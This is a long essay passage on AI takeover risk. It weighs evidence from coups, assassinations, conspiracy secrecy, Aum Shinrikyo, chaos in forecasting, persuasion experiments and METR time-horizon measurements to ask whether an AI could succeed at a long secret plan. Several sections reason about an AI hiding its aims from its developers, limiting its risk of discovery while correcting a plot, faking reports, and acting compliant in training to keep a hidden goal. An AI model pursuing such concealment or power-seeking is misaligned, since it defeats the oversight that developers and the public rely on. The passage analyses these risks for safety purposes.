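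Against an opponent, only relative skill matters. Suppose the attacker's chance at each stage is *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the attacker's skill and *b* the defender's. If they are equally skilled, each has a 50% chance, so an attacker who must win five stages in a row succeeds 3% of the time. Doubling the attacker's skill raises this to 13%, but if the defender's skill also doubles, it falls back to 3%. An attacker ten times as skilled as the defender would succeed 62% of the time.

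A very capable AI might have a lead like that over unaided people, but it would have a smaller one over people who were using other AIs to watch for it. A more skilled side can also lose to a stronger one. The German army of 1941 was probably better than the Red Army, division for division, but it ran out of divisions first.

Skill can also deny the opponent time to adapt. In France the decisive part of the campaign took ten days, and most French responses came a day or more too late. The Soviets had five months to adapt to the same generals and methods. Length does matter for a plan that somebody is resisting, because each extra day gives the enemy another chance to respond, however well the attacker performs each step. But only the time after the enemy notices counts. Germany spent months preparing to attack France, and most of that work did not hurt its chances, because the French were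 preparing for a different attack.

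## Coups and secret plots

Surprise gave Germany a head start of a few days in France. Officers plotting a coup need surprise far more, because their government could quickly arrest them all if it found out. An AI that wanted power would likewise have to hide that from people who could switch it off, so coups, assassinations and terrorist plots look like a closer match for a dangerous AI than bridges or reactors. Researchers who count coups also record whether the plotters gained power, which is closer to what matters for AI risk than whether a railway kept to its budget.

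The comparison between coups and AI plans is far from perfect. A general who launches a coup already has soldiers who obey him, and he takes over a state that mostly keeps working. An AI might have no such following. Its developer might also watch it more closely than any general is watched, since the developer can read records of what it does and test copies of it in invented situations. However, an AI might be able to copy itself or talk to thousands of people at once, which no general can do.

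### How often coups succeed

The political scientists Powell and Thyne published a widely used count of coups in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). They define a coup attempt as an illegal and open move by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the country's chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet hardliners who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. Powell and Thyne admit that a week is somewhat arbitrary. They rejected judging success by whether the plotters installed the government they wanted, because coup leaders almost always say they are acting for democracy and nobody can check whether they mean it.

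"Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010" lists 457 coup attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. The success rate was between 46% and 56% in every region except Europe, where four of 12 attempts succeeded.

Later figures suggest that the success rate is still about half. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* takes 245 successful coups up to 2024 from the same dataset, and the Noon Post gives 492 attempts, though the two sources may have used different versions of it. In August 2026 Powell and Thyne warned that substantial revisions were coming, so the exact figures may change. Plotters in Africa have succeeded more often recently. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* counts 11 successes and five failures there between 2020 and late 2025.

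A success rate of one half is high for a plan that a government is trying to stop. It is this high partly because plotters choose when to act, and partly because the definition of a coup excludes attempts by rebels, crowds and foreign armies. Everyone on the list started inside the state, often with troops and legitimate access to government buildings. Even insiders can fail if others don't join them, as Senegal's prime minister did in 1962 when he couldn't win enough support in the army.

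The coup figures are of little use for judging an AI that starts with no access to anything important. They are more relevant to one that people have already put in charge of computer systems, money or weapons. Powell and Thyne also exclude 52 events in which leaders in office seized extra powers. An AI with a lot of legitimate authority might be more like those leaders than like coup plotters.

The success rate also depends on the targets. More than two-thirds of the attempts took place in Africa and the Americas, and less than 3% in Europe. Plotters mostly move against governments they think are weak, so a success rate of one half is a poor estimate for countries where coups are rarely attempted.

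### Plots that never became attempts

Powell and Thyne leave out plots that nobody acted on. The press misses many of them, and governments invent others as an excuse to arrest opponents. In October 2000, for example, Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, but nobody can tell whether the officers would have acted. Powell and Thyne dropped 167 events from earlier lists because they found no open attempt to take power.

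The 49.7% figure is therefore the chance that a coup succeeds once the plotters have acted. The chance that a plot succeeds, counted from the plotters' first conversation, must be lower, because plots that end before an attempt also count as failures.

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, does record conspiracies that the authorities thwarted, so its data give a rough idea of the difference. It covers 1945 to early 2026. The last row below adds an invented number of unrecorded plots, equal to the number of known ones:

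| What counts as a try | Successes | Tries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open attempts | 472 | 880 | 54% |
| Open attempts and known conspiracies | 472 | 1,161 | 41% |
| The same, plus 281 plots that left no record | 472 | 1,442 | 33% |

The true number of unrecorded plots could be much larger. If there were 1,161 of them, the rate would fall to 20%.

Other errors lower the 41%. Any plots that governments made up count as failures, and some successes may be missing, since a president whom the generals privately force out "for health reasons" can look like one who resigned. Plotters who lose their nerve also haven't necessarily failed, because they can wait a year and try again.

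Plots that the police break up show that people can stop a hostile plan by watching for its preparations, though this protection depends on how well they watch. The missing plots therefore help the sceptic's case somewhat, but they don't support the claim that long plans fail because of their own complexity.

### Attempts on leaders' lives

Killing a leader takes fewer people than replacing one, but it succeeds less often. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found 298 assassination attempts on national leaders since 1875, of which 59 (20%) succeeded, according to NBER's summary *Do Assassinations Change History?* (2008). The summary describes all 298 as cases in which the attacker fired the gun or set off the bomb, but Jones and Olken's paper lists only 251 such cases, which makes the success rate 24%. As with coups, including plots that ended before the attack would lower the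 rate.

Luck often decides whether these attempts succeed. In 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off. Jones and Olken use this randomness as a natural experiment, comparing countries whose leaders were assassinated with countries whose leaders survived an attempt. Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the year after an autocrat was killed than in the year after a failed attempt. Killing a democratic leader didn't substantially change a country's institutions, so an assassin can kill a leader without bringing about the political change they wanted.

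One in five attempts to assassinate a national leader has succeeded, and people have tried so often that an assassin has killed a leader in nearly two of every three years since 1950. If many AI systems, or many people using them, each occasionally attempted something terrible, a low success rate for each would likewise be little comfort.

### How long people can keep a secret

A plot that takes years has to stay secret for years. David Robert Grimes, then at Oxford, tried to put numbers on this in the journal PLOS ONE. He wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumes that everyone who knows the secret has the same small chance *p* of giving it away each year, on purpose or by accident, and that one leak is enough to expose it. If *N* people keep the secret for *t* years:

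chance of exposure = 1 − e^(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*))

If each of *N* people has a chance *p* of leaking in a given year, the chance that at least one of them leaks that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The formula uses this chance as a constant hazard rate. When it is small, doubling the number of people has about the same effect as doubling the number of years.

Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals: the internet surveillance programme PRISM, which Edward Snowden exposed; the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left black men with syphilis untreated; and misleading forensic work at the FBI. For each, he took the number of people who might have known and the years until exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by then. His estimates were about 4 leaks per million people per year for PRISM, almost the same for Tuskegee, and about 245 for the FBI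 case.

If 1,000 people try to keep a secret for ten years, the PRISM rate implies about a 0.4% chance of a leak each year and about a 4% chance of exposure over the decade. The FBI rate implies a 22% chance each year and an 89% chance over the decade.

| People | Years | Exposed, at the PRISM rate | Exposed, at the FBI rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.008% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 10 | 0.08% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4% | 89% |
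| 30,000 | 10 | 68% | over 99.9% |

Critics found an error within days. Grimes had also modelled groups that shrink as members die, and his curves for these groups showed the chance that the secret was out rising for some years and then falling. Robbins (2017) points out in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that an exposed conspiracy can't become secret again. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a reader comment on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016) traced the error to a formula that works only when the group stays the same size.

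Grimes replaced the formula in *Correction* (March 2016). In one of his examples, the number of conspirators starts at 5,000 and halves every ten years. The original curve peaked at 12% and then fell, but the corrected curve rises towards 30% and levels off. The results for groups of constant size, including the table above, didn't change.

The formula also treats a probability as a rate, so it would give only a 63% chance of exposure within a year even if every member were certain to leak in that year. This hardly matters for small groups.

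The estimates of *p* are a bigger problem. They come from only three cases, and the highest rate is 60 times the lowest. Robbins points out that the PRISM figure counts all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency, including janitors. If only 300 of them knew, the leak rate per person would be a hundred times higher. Grimes deliberately overcounted the people who knew, to be generous to conspirators. But Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that all three secrets came out, and that nobody can count the ones that didn't. Leaving those out makes people seem more likely to leak than they are. The two biases work in opposite directions, and there is no way to tell which is larger.

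Hagen also reports the philosopher David Coady's argument that a plot's exposure doesn't mean it failed, since many plots need to stay secret only until they have worked. By Grimes's count, the Tuskegee doctors withheld an effective treatment for 25 years before a colleague went to the press, far too late for many of the men.

The evidence supports only the fairly modest conclusion that small groups can keep secrets much longer than large ones. Grimes thinks that lasting secrets depend more on limiting the number of people involved than on finding unusually discreet people. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) quotes Machiavelli, who in 1517 called it miraculous for many men to keep a conspiracy secret for long.

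An AI might carry out a plot without human conspirators if the people it hired or deceived didn't know what they were helping with. Outsiders could still discover the plot, a possibility Grimes leaves out, and a company that reads its agents' records is looking for such plots. The number of AI copies can't simply replace *N*, the number of conspirators, because if one copy would confess under questioning, the others probably would too.

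### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, shows how much harm a badly run plot can do. Shoko Asahara founded it in the 1980s and came to preach that the world would soon end. The sect had plenty of money and thousands of followers, some of them trained scientists. Its leaders secretly set up programmes to make biological and chemical weapons.

For *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) studied these programmes by interviewing and corresponding with former leaders of the sect, some of them on death row. They concluded that the biological programme failed. The sect tried several times in the early 1990s to use what it had made, and apparently harmed nobody. The authorities didn't recognise these attempts as attacks, so the sect could continue. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* notes that this failure has attracted far less attention than the chemical attacks.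 People who judge such groups only by their famous successes will overrate their competence.

The chemical attacks also began with a failure. Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, describes three within about a year:

| Date | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 1994 | The leader of a rival religious group | The attack failed and exposed the attackers themselves |
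| June 1994 | The town of Matsumoto | Seven people died |
| March 1995 | The Tokyo underground | Thirteen people died and more than 5,500 suffered injuries |

Asahara's control over the sect let him start an expensive programme without asking anyone and keep paying for it after it had disappointed him. Danzig and colleagues found that repeated accidents didn't deter the leaders. But the same hierarchy also distorted the work, because followers had little reason to tell Asahara that something wouldn't succeed. Leaders persuaded, isolated or killed members who objected.

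The sect was not especially good at hiding. In 1989 members murdered a lawyer who was preparing a case against it, along with his wife and baby son. People suspected the sect almost at once, but its legal status as a religion made the police cautious. After the Matsumoto attack, detectives concentrated on an innocent local man who had called for help and whose wife was among the worst injured. Even so, Danzig and colleagues found that occasional police attention, or the fear of it, badly disrupted the weapons program. In early 1995 a newspaper report led the sect to dismantle or hide much of the program.

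Asahara ordered the Tokyo attack to head off a police raid he was expecting. The police still raided the sect's buildings two days later, and they arrested him in May. Aum achieved none of its aims, which were to stop the raid, bring about the end of the world and take over Japan, but it killed about twenty people in those attacks and injured thousands. A planner who mostly fails can do this much harm if failed attempts go unnoticed. The danger therefore depends on both the plotter's skill and the detection rate, the chance that someone notices a failed attempt and stops further ones.

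### Why secrecy changes the odds

Oakland's hangar needed dozens of agreements, and every partner could hold out for concessions. Plotters need only the consent of a few people they have picked, so they avoid much of what delays an open project. But secrecy limits their labour and expertise, because they can't advertise for an engineer, and each specialist they recruit is one more person who might talk. An AI could differ most from human plotters here, because it could supply many skills itself.

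The decisive phase of a plot is also short, even when preparation takes months. In Benin in December 2025, the government regained full control within a day. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) warns American officials that protecting their interests in such a crisis depends heavily on its early hours. This speed gives opponents little time to adapt, but it also gives the plotters little time to fix mistakes. Officers who fail to win over a key regiment may be in prison within hours, whereas Vogtle's builders had years to replace bad cables.

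No outsider reviews a secret plot. This protects it from regulators and from sponsors who might lose patience and cancel it, as the owners of the Summer reactors did. But it also leaves nobody independent to tell the leaders when they are wrong, which was one of Aum's problems. An AI might partly compensate by having a second copy check its plans, though the copy could miss the same errors.

Finally, it is much harder for a plotter than for a builder to learn by trial and error. A contractor who pours bad concrete can pour it again, but a plotter whose rehearsal attracts attention may never get another chance. Even an AI that had rehearsed on a computer would have to try the parts that depend on real people for the first time in front of them. If someone reported it, its developer might shut down every copy at once.

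## Whether any agent can plan far ahead: Barak and Edelman's argument

A plotter who can't rehearse has to predict how people will react. Greater intelligence might improve those predictions, but some events may be too far off for anyone to predict. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman used this idea to argue that an AI planner would have little advantage over people with AI tools of their own. They expect AI to surpass people at programming, hacking and parts of science, and they accept for the sake of argument that somebody could build an AI that plans years ahead.

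Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if somebody can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design or a program. They call a goal long-term if nobody can tell whether a strategy was good until someone has carried it out, as with making a company as valuable as possible over ten years or taking over the world.

The further ahead a planner looks, the more people and accidents can affect the outcome. A clever forecaster beats a simple rule of thumb over short periods, but past some point both do equally badly. So Barak and Edelman expect intelligence to help a lot with short-term goals and much less with long-term ones. If they are right, people could use AIs with short-term goals for engineering and computer security, make the long-term decisions themselves, and still get most of the benefit of AI.

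Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by an AI. A chess program may sacrifice its queen for reasons that only a huge tree of moves and replies can explain. An AI chief executive that played this "3-dimensional chess" would be asking its board to trust it blindly, and they think the world is too noisy for such strategies to work. An AI adviser could justify each decision by a gain that people can measure. For example, it could recommend selling a product at a loss to win customers.

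Barak and Edelman also think long-term planning is hard to teach. If an AI in training gets a reward only at the end of a long task, and any step can lead to a dead end, it will rarely earn a reward to learn from. They therefore expect developers to train AIs mostly on short tasks. But an AI can learn about long-term events from short tasks. Language models train mainly by predicting the next word, yet they have picked up a good deal about how companies and governments behave over years.

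### Whether leaders are unusually intelligent

Barak and Edelman's main evidence about people comes from Swedish army entrance tests, which researchers matched to the men's later jobs:

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Heads of companies with 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
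| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Heads of companies with 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean. Leaders actually score lower than doctors, though the heads of large companies earn three times as much.

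Several readers disputed this inference in the comments on *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* at LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. One pointed out that if other traits matter too, selecting leaders for those traits will lower their average intelligence score. Suppose success depends equally on five unrelated traits, including intelligence. The most suitable one in a thousand people would then average only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on intelligence, even though no other trait matters more. To get the 0.85 in the table, intelligence would need a correlation of about 0.25 with overall suitability. That correlation is modest, but the gap in intelligence between an AI and humans might be far larger than the gap between doctors and mayors, and we can't tell from the Swedish data what would happen then.

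The table also gives some support to the other side, because heads of large companies score higher than heads of small ones. Doctors have to pass selective exams, so their scores partly reflect how medical schools choose students. Edelman later agreed that this might be the weakest part of the essay.

### How chaos limits forecasts

Physics offers a stronger argument for limits on prediction. A system is chaotic if small errors in measuring it grow exponentially, so that two nearly identical starting points soon lead to very different results. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses this to show that some predictions are impossible for any agent, however intelligent. Weather simulations work well for a few days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than the historical average for the same place and time of year.

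Suppose a forecast starts with an error of one part in a million, and the error doubles every day. After 20 days it has grown about a millionfold (2²⁰ ≈ 1,050,000), so the forecast is useless. A thousandfold improvement in the first measurement buys only ten more days, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000:

| Error at the start | Days until the forecast is useless |
|---|---|
| One part in a million | 20 |
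| One part in a billion | 30 |
| One part in a trillion | 40 |

Heninger (2023) gives a similar example from pinball. The uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disk. Better measurement can't remove that error, because quantum physics rules out perfect measurement.

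This is a good argument against some stories about AI. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes one in which an AI says something that makes its user speak in a slightly different tone to the next person. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with tiny factories killing everyone. To plan this chain, the AI would have to predict something unpredictable somewhere along it.

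But a long time horizon doesn't always make prediction hard. NASA's New Horizons probe took nine and a half years to reach Pluto and needed only a few small course corrections. AI Impacts estimates that errors in predicting a chaotic network of brain cells grow large in less than a second, while the slow churning of rock beneath the Earth's crust probably stays predictable for at least 100,000 years. Averages can also stay predictable when details don't. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Stockholm on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

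The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy made a related objection to Barak and Edelman, arguing that wealth and technology have grown for a very long time without settling into a random pattern, so a planner can aim to gain more of both. Barak replied that simple rules capture such trends well and that the rest is noise nobody can predict. That may be true of forecasts, but an agent also has to act, and a simple rule that could predict faster computers couldn't have designed their chips.

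AI Impacts takes chaos seriously but doubts Barak and Edelman's conclusion. It thinks people with narrow AI tools probably couldn't match a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that are perfectly predictable.

### Steering without a long forecast

Good pinball players only have to predict the next shot, so they don't calculate 12 bounces ahead. As Heninger acknowledges, they catch the ball with a flipper, aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it, and repeat. In the discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, one reader quotes the writer Gwern, who says that professionals can play for days without losing a ball and are limited mainly by fatigue.

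The same arithmetic that defeats a forecaster is much kinder to an agent that can make corrections. Suppose errors still double every day, but the agent can measure only to within 1%, which is ten thousand times worse than one part in a million. A forecast that starts with that error is useless within a week. If the agent keeps measuring and correcting instead, its largest error depends on how quickly it does so:

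| How the agent corrects errors | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Every day | 2% |
| Every three days | 8% |
| Every day, but each correction takes three days to work | 16% |
| Every seven days | over 100%, so it loses control |

The agent that corrects every day can continue indefinitely, while the far more accurate forecaster fails after 20 days.

Each correction also has to be large enough to offset the error's growth. If the agent can remove at most one percentage point of error a day, it can hold an error of 1% steady, because the error doubles to 2% each day and the agent brings it back to 1%. Any larger error keeps growing despite the corrections. An error of 1.5%, for example, doubles to 3%, falls to 2% after the correction, and doubles to 4% the next day.

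One reader in the pinball discussion says that speed, good prediction and powerful interventions can substitute for one another. A tokamak, a machine for nuclear fusion, holds a gas so hot and turbulent that it would escape within milliseconds if left alone, but fairly simple controllers can contain it because they react so fast. A rigid pendulum balanced upside down normally falls over, but it will stay up if a motor shakes its pivot up and down quickly enough, even if nothing measures which way the pendulum is leaning. Instability can even help, since a tiny push at the right moment may have a large effect.

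These machines have advantages that a plotter would often lack. A tokamak's engineers know exactly what they want the gas to do, and their sensors measure it thousands of times a second. Somebody trying to change a country's politics may get a poll once a month, and may not learn for a year whether a new ally is loyal. Correcting a plan through feedback requires frequent observation, the ability to act and enough time for the action to work. The Allies advancing on Arnhem could see their problems and fix them, but the fixes came too late.

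Still, a capable planner can choose plans that suit these limits. A reply to *Superintelligence is not omniscience* suggests that an AI asked to solve a problem would avoid plans that rely on predicting the unpredictable. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what an AI could do, but concludes that an AI could still outsmart humanity. If long plans gave an AI no advantage, it could use short ones. One of Barak and Edelman's readers gives the example of an AI that relies on its engineering skill to break into as many computers as possible.

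### Whether people could rely on their AI tools

The other half of Barak and Edelman's argument is that people will have AIs too. They suggest using these AIs to write software with mathematical proofs that it is secure, which would also protect against human criminals. This helps only if the AIs do what their owners want.

One reader describes how a short-term AI might come to care about the long term. Suppose a company rewards a programming AI for good user reports in the first hour after a release, and the AI learns to fake them. Months later the company finds out and trains it to stop. The AI may learn to be honest, or it may learn to fake only what nobody will ever discover. In the second case, the company has unintentionally taught a short-term tool to care about what happens months later.

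The same reader adds that an AI which already had a long-term goal might perform well in training so that its developers wouldn't change the goal. Barak and Edelman's argument requires most AI tools to avoid both problems. They replied that their critics also rely on a strong assumption, because people would lose control only if such failures happened very consistently. That reply seems too strong, since a few disloyal systems in charge of computer security could do a lot of damage. But people would have an advantage over an AI acting for itself, because others would be more willing to trust and work with them.

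### Persuasion and forecasting

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more specifically that trained people in many fields already do almost as well as is possible, given the role of chance. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan still defends their wider view of AI, at least until a development such as AI improving itself breaks with past patterns.

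Barak and Edelman are sceptical about persuasion too. They point out that being much cleverer than a dog doesn't make it easy to take away its bone. (A reader answers that people are better at it than other dogs are, because they can offer the dog something it likes more.)

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this on people instead. Volunteers in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them came back for a second study after eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it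 would have written in their place. The table compares each group's effect with that of a chat about something unrelated:

| Human persuaders | Shift in views (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| The same coached debaters, against an AI limited to human speed and length | 9.7 | 0.0 |

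None of the 275 people in these groups did better than the AI's average. But the last row shows that its lead came from writing longer messages faster. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that human slowness doesn't matter for most tasks. It mattered here, and nothing would normally force an AI to slow down. An AI pretending to be a person might have to write at human speed, though, and so lose this advantage in each conversation. It could make up for that by holding thousands of conversations at once.

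Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. This still doesn't test whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to a similar test because people often give to charity anyway. Getting a guard to risk prison is much harder. The results leave Narayanan and Kapoor's exact prediction open, but they show that text can change minds much more effectively than trained people did.

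Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate. The AI in these experiments didn't need to simulate anyone's brain, because it could use each reply as feedback and respond to it, typically about six times in a conversation.

The limits on performance may be tighter in forecasting than in persuasion, so an AI's success at persuasion doesn't show that it can beat expert forecasters. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the best possible forecast, 70%, scores 0.21 on average, and a forecast of 60% scores 0.22. On questions like that, even the best possible AI could hardly improve on a good human.

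But the same event can be easier for one forecaster to predict than for another. A coin toss is fifty-fifty to most people, while a robot with a high-speed camera might work out how the coin will land. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, objects that people often assume the best human in a field has reached the limit, until someone better comes along. That is a fair warning, though the next champion might be only slightly better, such as a runner who takes four seconds off the mile record.

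A small lead in forecasting can also matter a lot. In June 1944 Allied forecasters predicted a short break in the bad weather over the Channel, and the Normandy landings went ahead. Field Marshal Erwin Rommel, who commanded the German forces on that coast, had gone home on leave, partly because German forecasters expected the bad weather to continue.

### Which plans need foresight

When a plan depends on a distant event that the planner can't influence or respond to, the plan is limited by how well the planner can predict that event. Market Garden needed three days of good weather, which its planners couldn't control, however skilled they were. Someone who poisons a well and leaves the country is in a similar position, since nobody will be there to adjust the plan if the villagers drink from the river instead.

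When a planner can see how a plan is going and change course, the limiting factor is execution. Vogtle's managers knew what a finished reactor looked like and could inspect the work every day, but they struggled to do the work properly and to notice when they hadn't. An AI that spent a year collecting money, computers and allies would mostly face the same kind of problem. Chaos would give people little protection against such a plan, because the AI could drop schemes that failed and wouldn't need to predict months ahead which would succeed.

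The decisive stage of a takeover might allow no time for corrections. But it would probably last hours or days rather than years, and the AI would need to predict only that far ahead. Barak and Edelman's argument implies that the AI's advantage over people would be greatest over such short periods.

An agent carrying out a secret plan risks discovery each time it checks on something or makes a correction. If every correction carries a 0.5% risk of discovery, an agent that makes one every day for 100 days has a 39% chance of being discovered. Correcting only every five days reduces this to 10%, but the agent then has to predict five days ahead instead of one. If errors double daily from 1%, they reach 32% between corrections instead of 2%.

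## How AI agents' success falls with the length of a task

Those error rates are only illustrations. The best-known measurements of how real agents do on long tasks come from METR, a non-profit research group. For each AI model, METR reports a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which it predicts that an agent using the model will succeed half the time. By November 2026 the leading models had reached about 40 hours. On a plan ten times as long, the same agents could succeed 0.1% or 20% of the time, depending on how quickly success falls with length, which the 50% time horizon doesn't measure.

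### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Jobs such as writing a function or training a program to sort data into categories fall in between. Each task comes with full instructions, and a scoring program marks the result as pass or fail.

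METR measures the length of a task by paying professionals to do it as fast as they can. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so that one very slow person doesn't distort the result. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (√(1 × 4) = 2), while the ordinary average is two and a half. When METR has no usable timing, it relies on an expert's estimate.

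The agent then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a 50% success rate for any β. With a 40-hour horizon and a β of 1, an agent would succeed on 80% of 10-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks.

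The hours in an agent's "40-hour horizon" measure how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent can work alone. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent can also spend weeks on short tasks. If it solves 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems, METR counts this as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to somebody who remembers the earlier ones. METR's tasks are therefore long in roughly the sense that matters for a serial plan.

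The people METR times are new to each task. Someone who had worked on the same software for years would often be faster, so a 40-hour task is more like a new contractor's first week than an experienced employee's week. METR's agents also face no opponent like the ones at Arnhem, and no sponsor who might cancel the project.

### From one hour to a working week

METR introduced the measure in March 2025. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour, and the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new set, the longest horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days on the old set.

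The change of tasks moved some individual estimates a lot. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while one version of GPT-4 lost more than half of its horizon. The estimates also became less certain as the horizons got longer:

| Model | Year of release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
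| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about half that the next month, and in March Cotra raised the prediction to more than 100 hours. By then METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. In May it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

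*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November with a new task set, which includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the longest horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. The result falls between Cotra's two forecasts, though the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

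The same models still did worse than people on tasks that need judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google imply far shorter time horizons on real research work.

### Compounding errors

The idea that an AI's success must fall exponentially with length is older than these measurements. In talks in 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied it to language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose each token has a chance *e* of introducing an error that later tokens can't correct. An answer of *n* tokens then has a (1 − *e*)ⁿ chance of being right, which is the serial formula with tokens as the steps. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a major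 redesign.

To have an even chance of getting 100,000 tokens right, an agent could make only about seven fatal errors per million tokens. Such a low rate sounded implausible in 2023, but agents now finish tasks on which they write at least that many tokens. Very few wrong tokens are fatal. An agent that writes a faulty line of code can run the program, read the error message and rewrite the line.

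In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a similar model with larger steps, in the half-life paper that Forethought published. He assumed a constant hazard rate over the human working time in a task, so that success falls as radioactive atoms decay:

S(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

An agent with a 40-hour horizon would complete 25% of 80-hour tasks and 12.5% of 120-hour tasks. The horizon *h* determines the whole curve, so the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time is always *h* divided by 69. Ord offered this as a starting assumption because it was the simplest model and fitted METR's data reasonably well.

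### Hamilton's reanalysis and Ord's change of mind

In a reanalysis of METR's data published on 23 January 2026, Gus Hamilton examined whether AI agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. The reanalysis began with an analogy to cancer. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, but it doesn't get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals have evolved better ways to correct errors.

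To test this, he used the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machines survive. It adds a second number to Ord's formula, the shape parameter *k*:

S(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, the formula is the same as Ord's. The hazard rate rises during a task if *k* is above 1 and falls if *k* is below 1.

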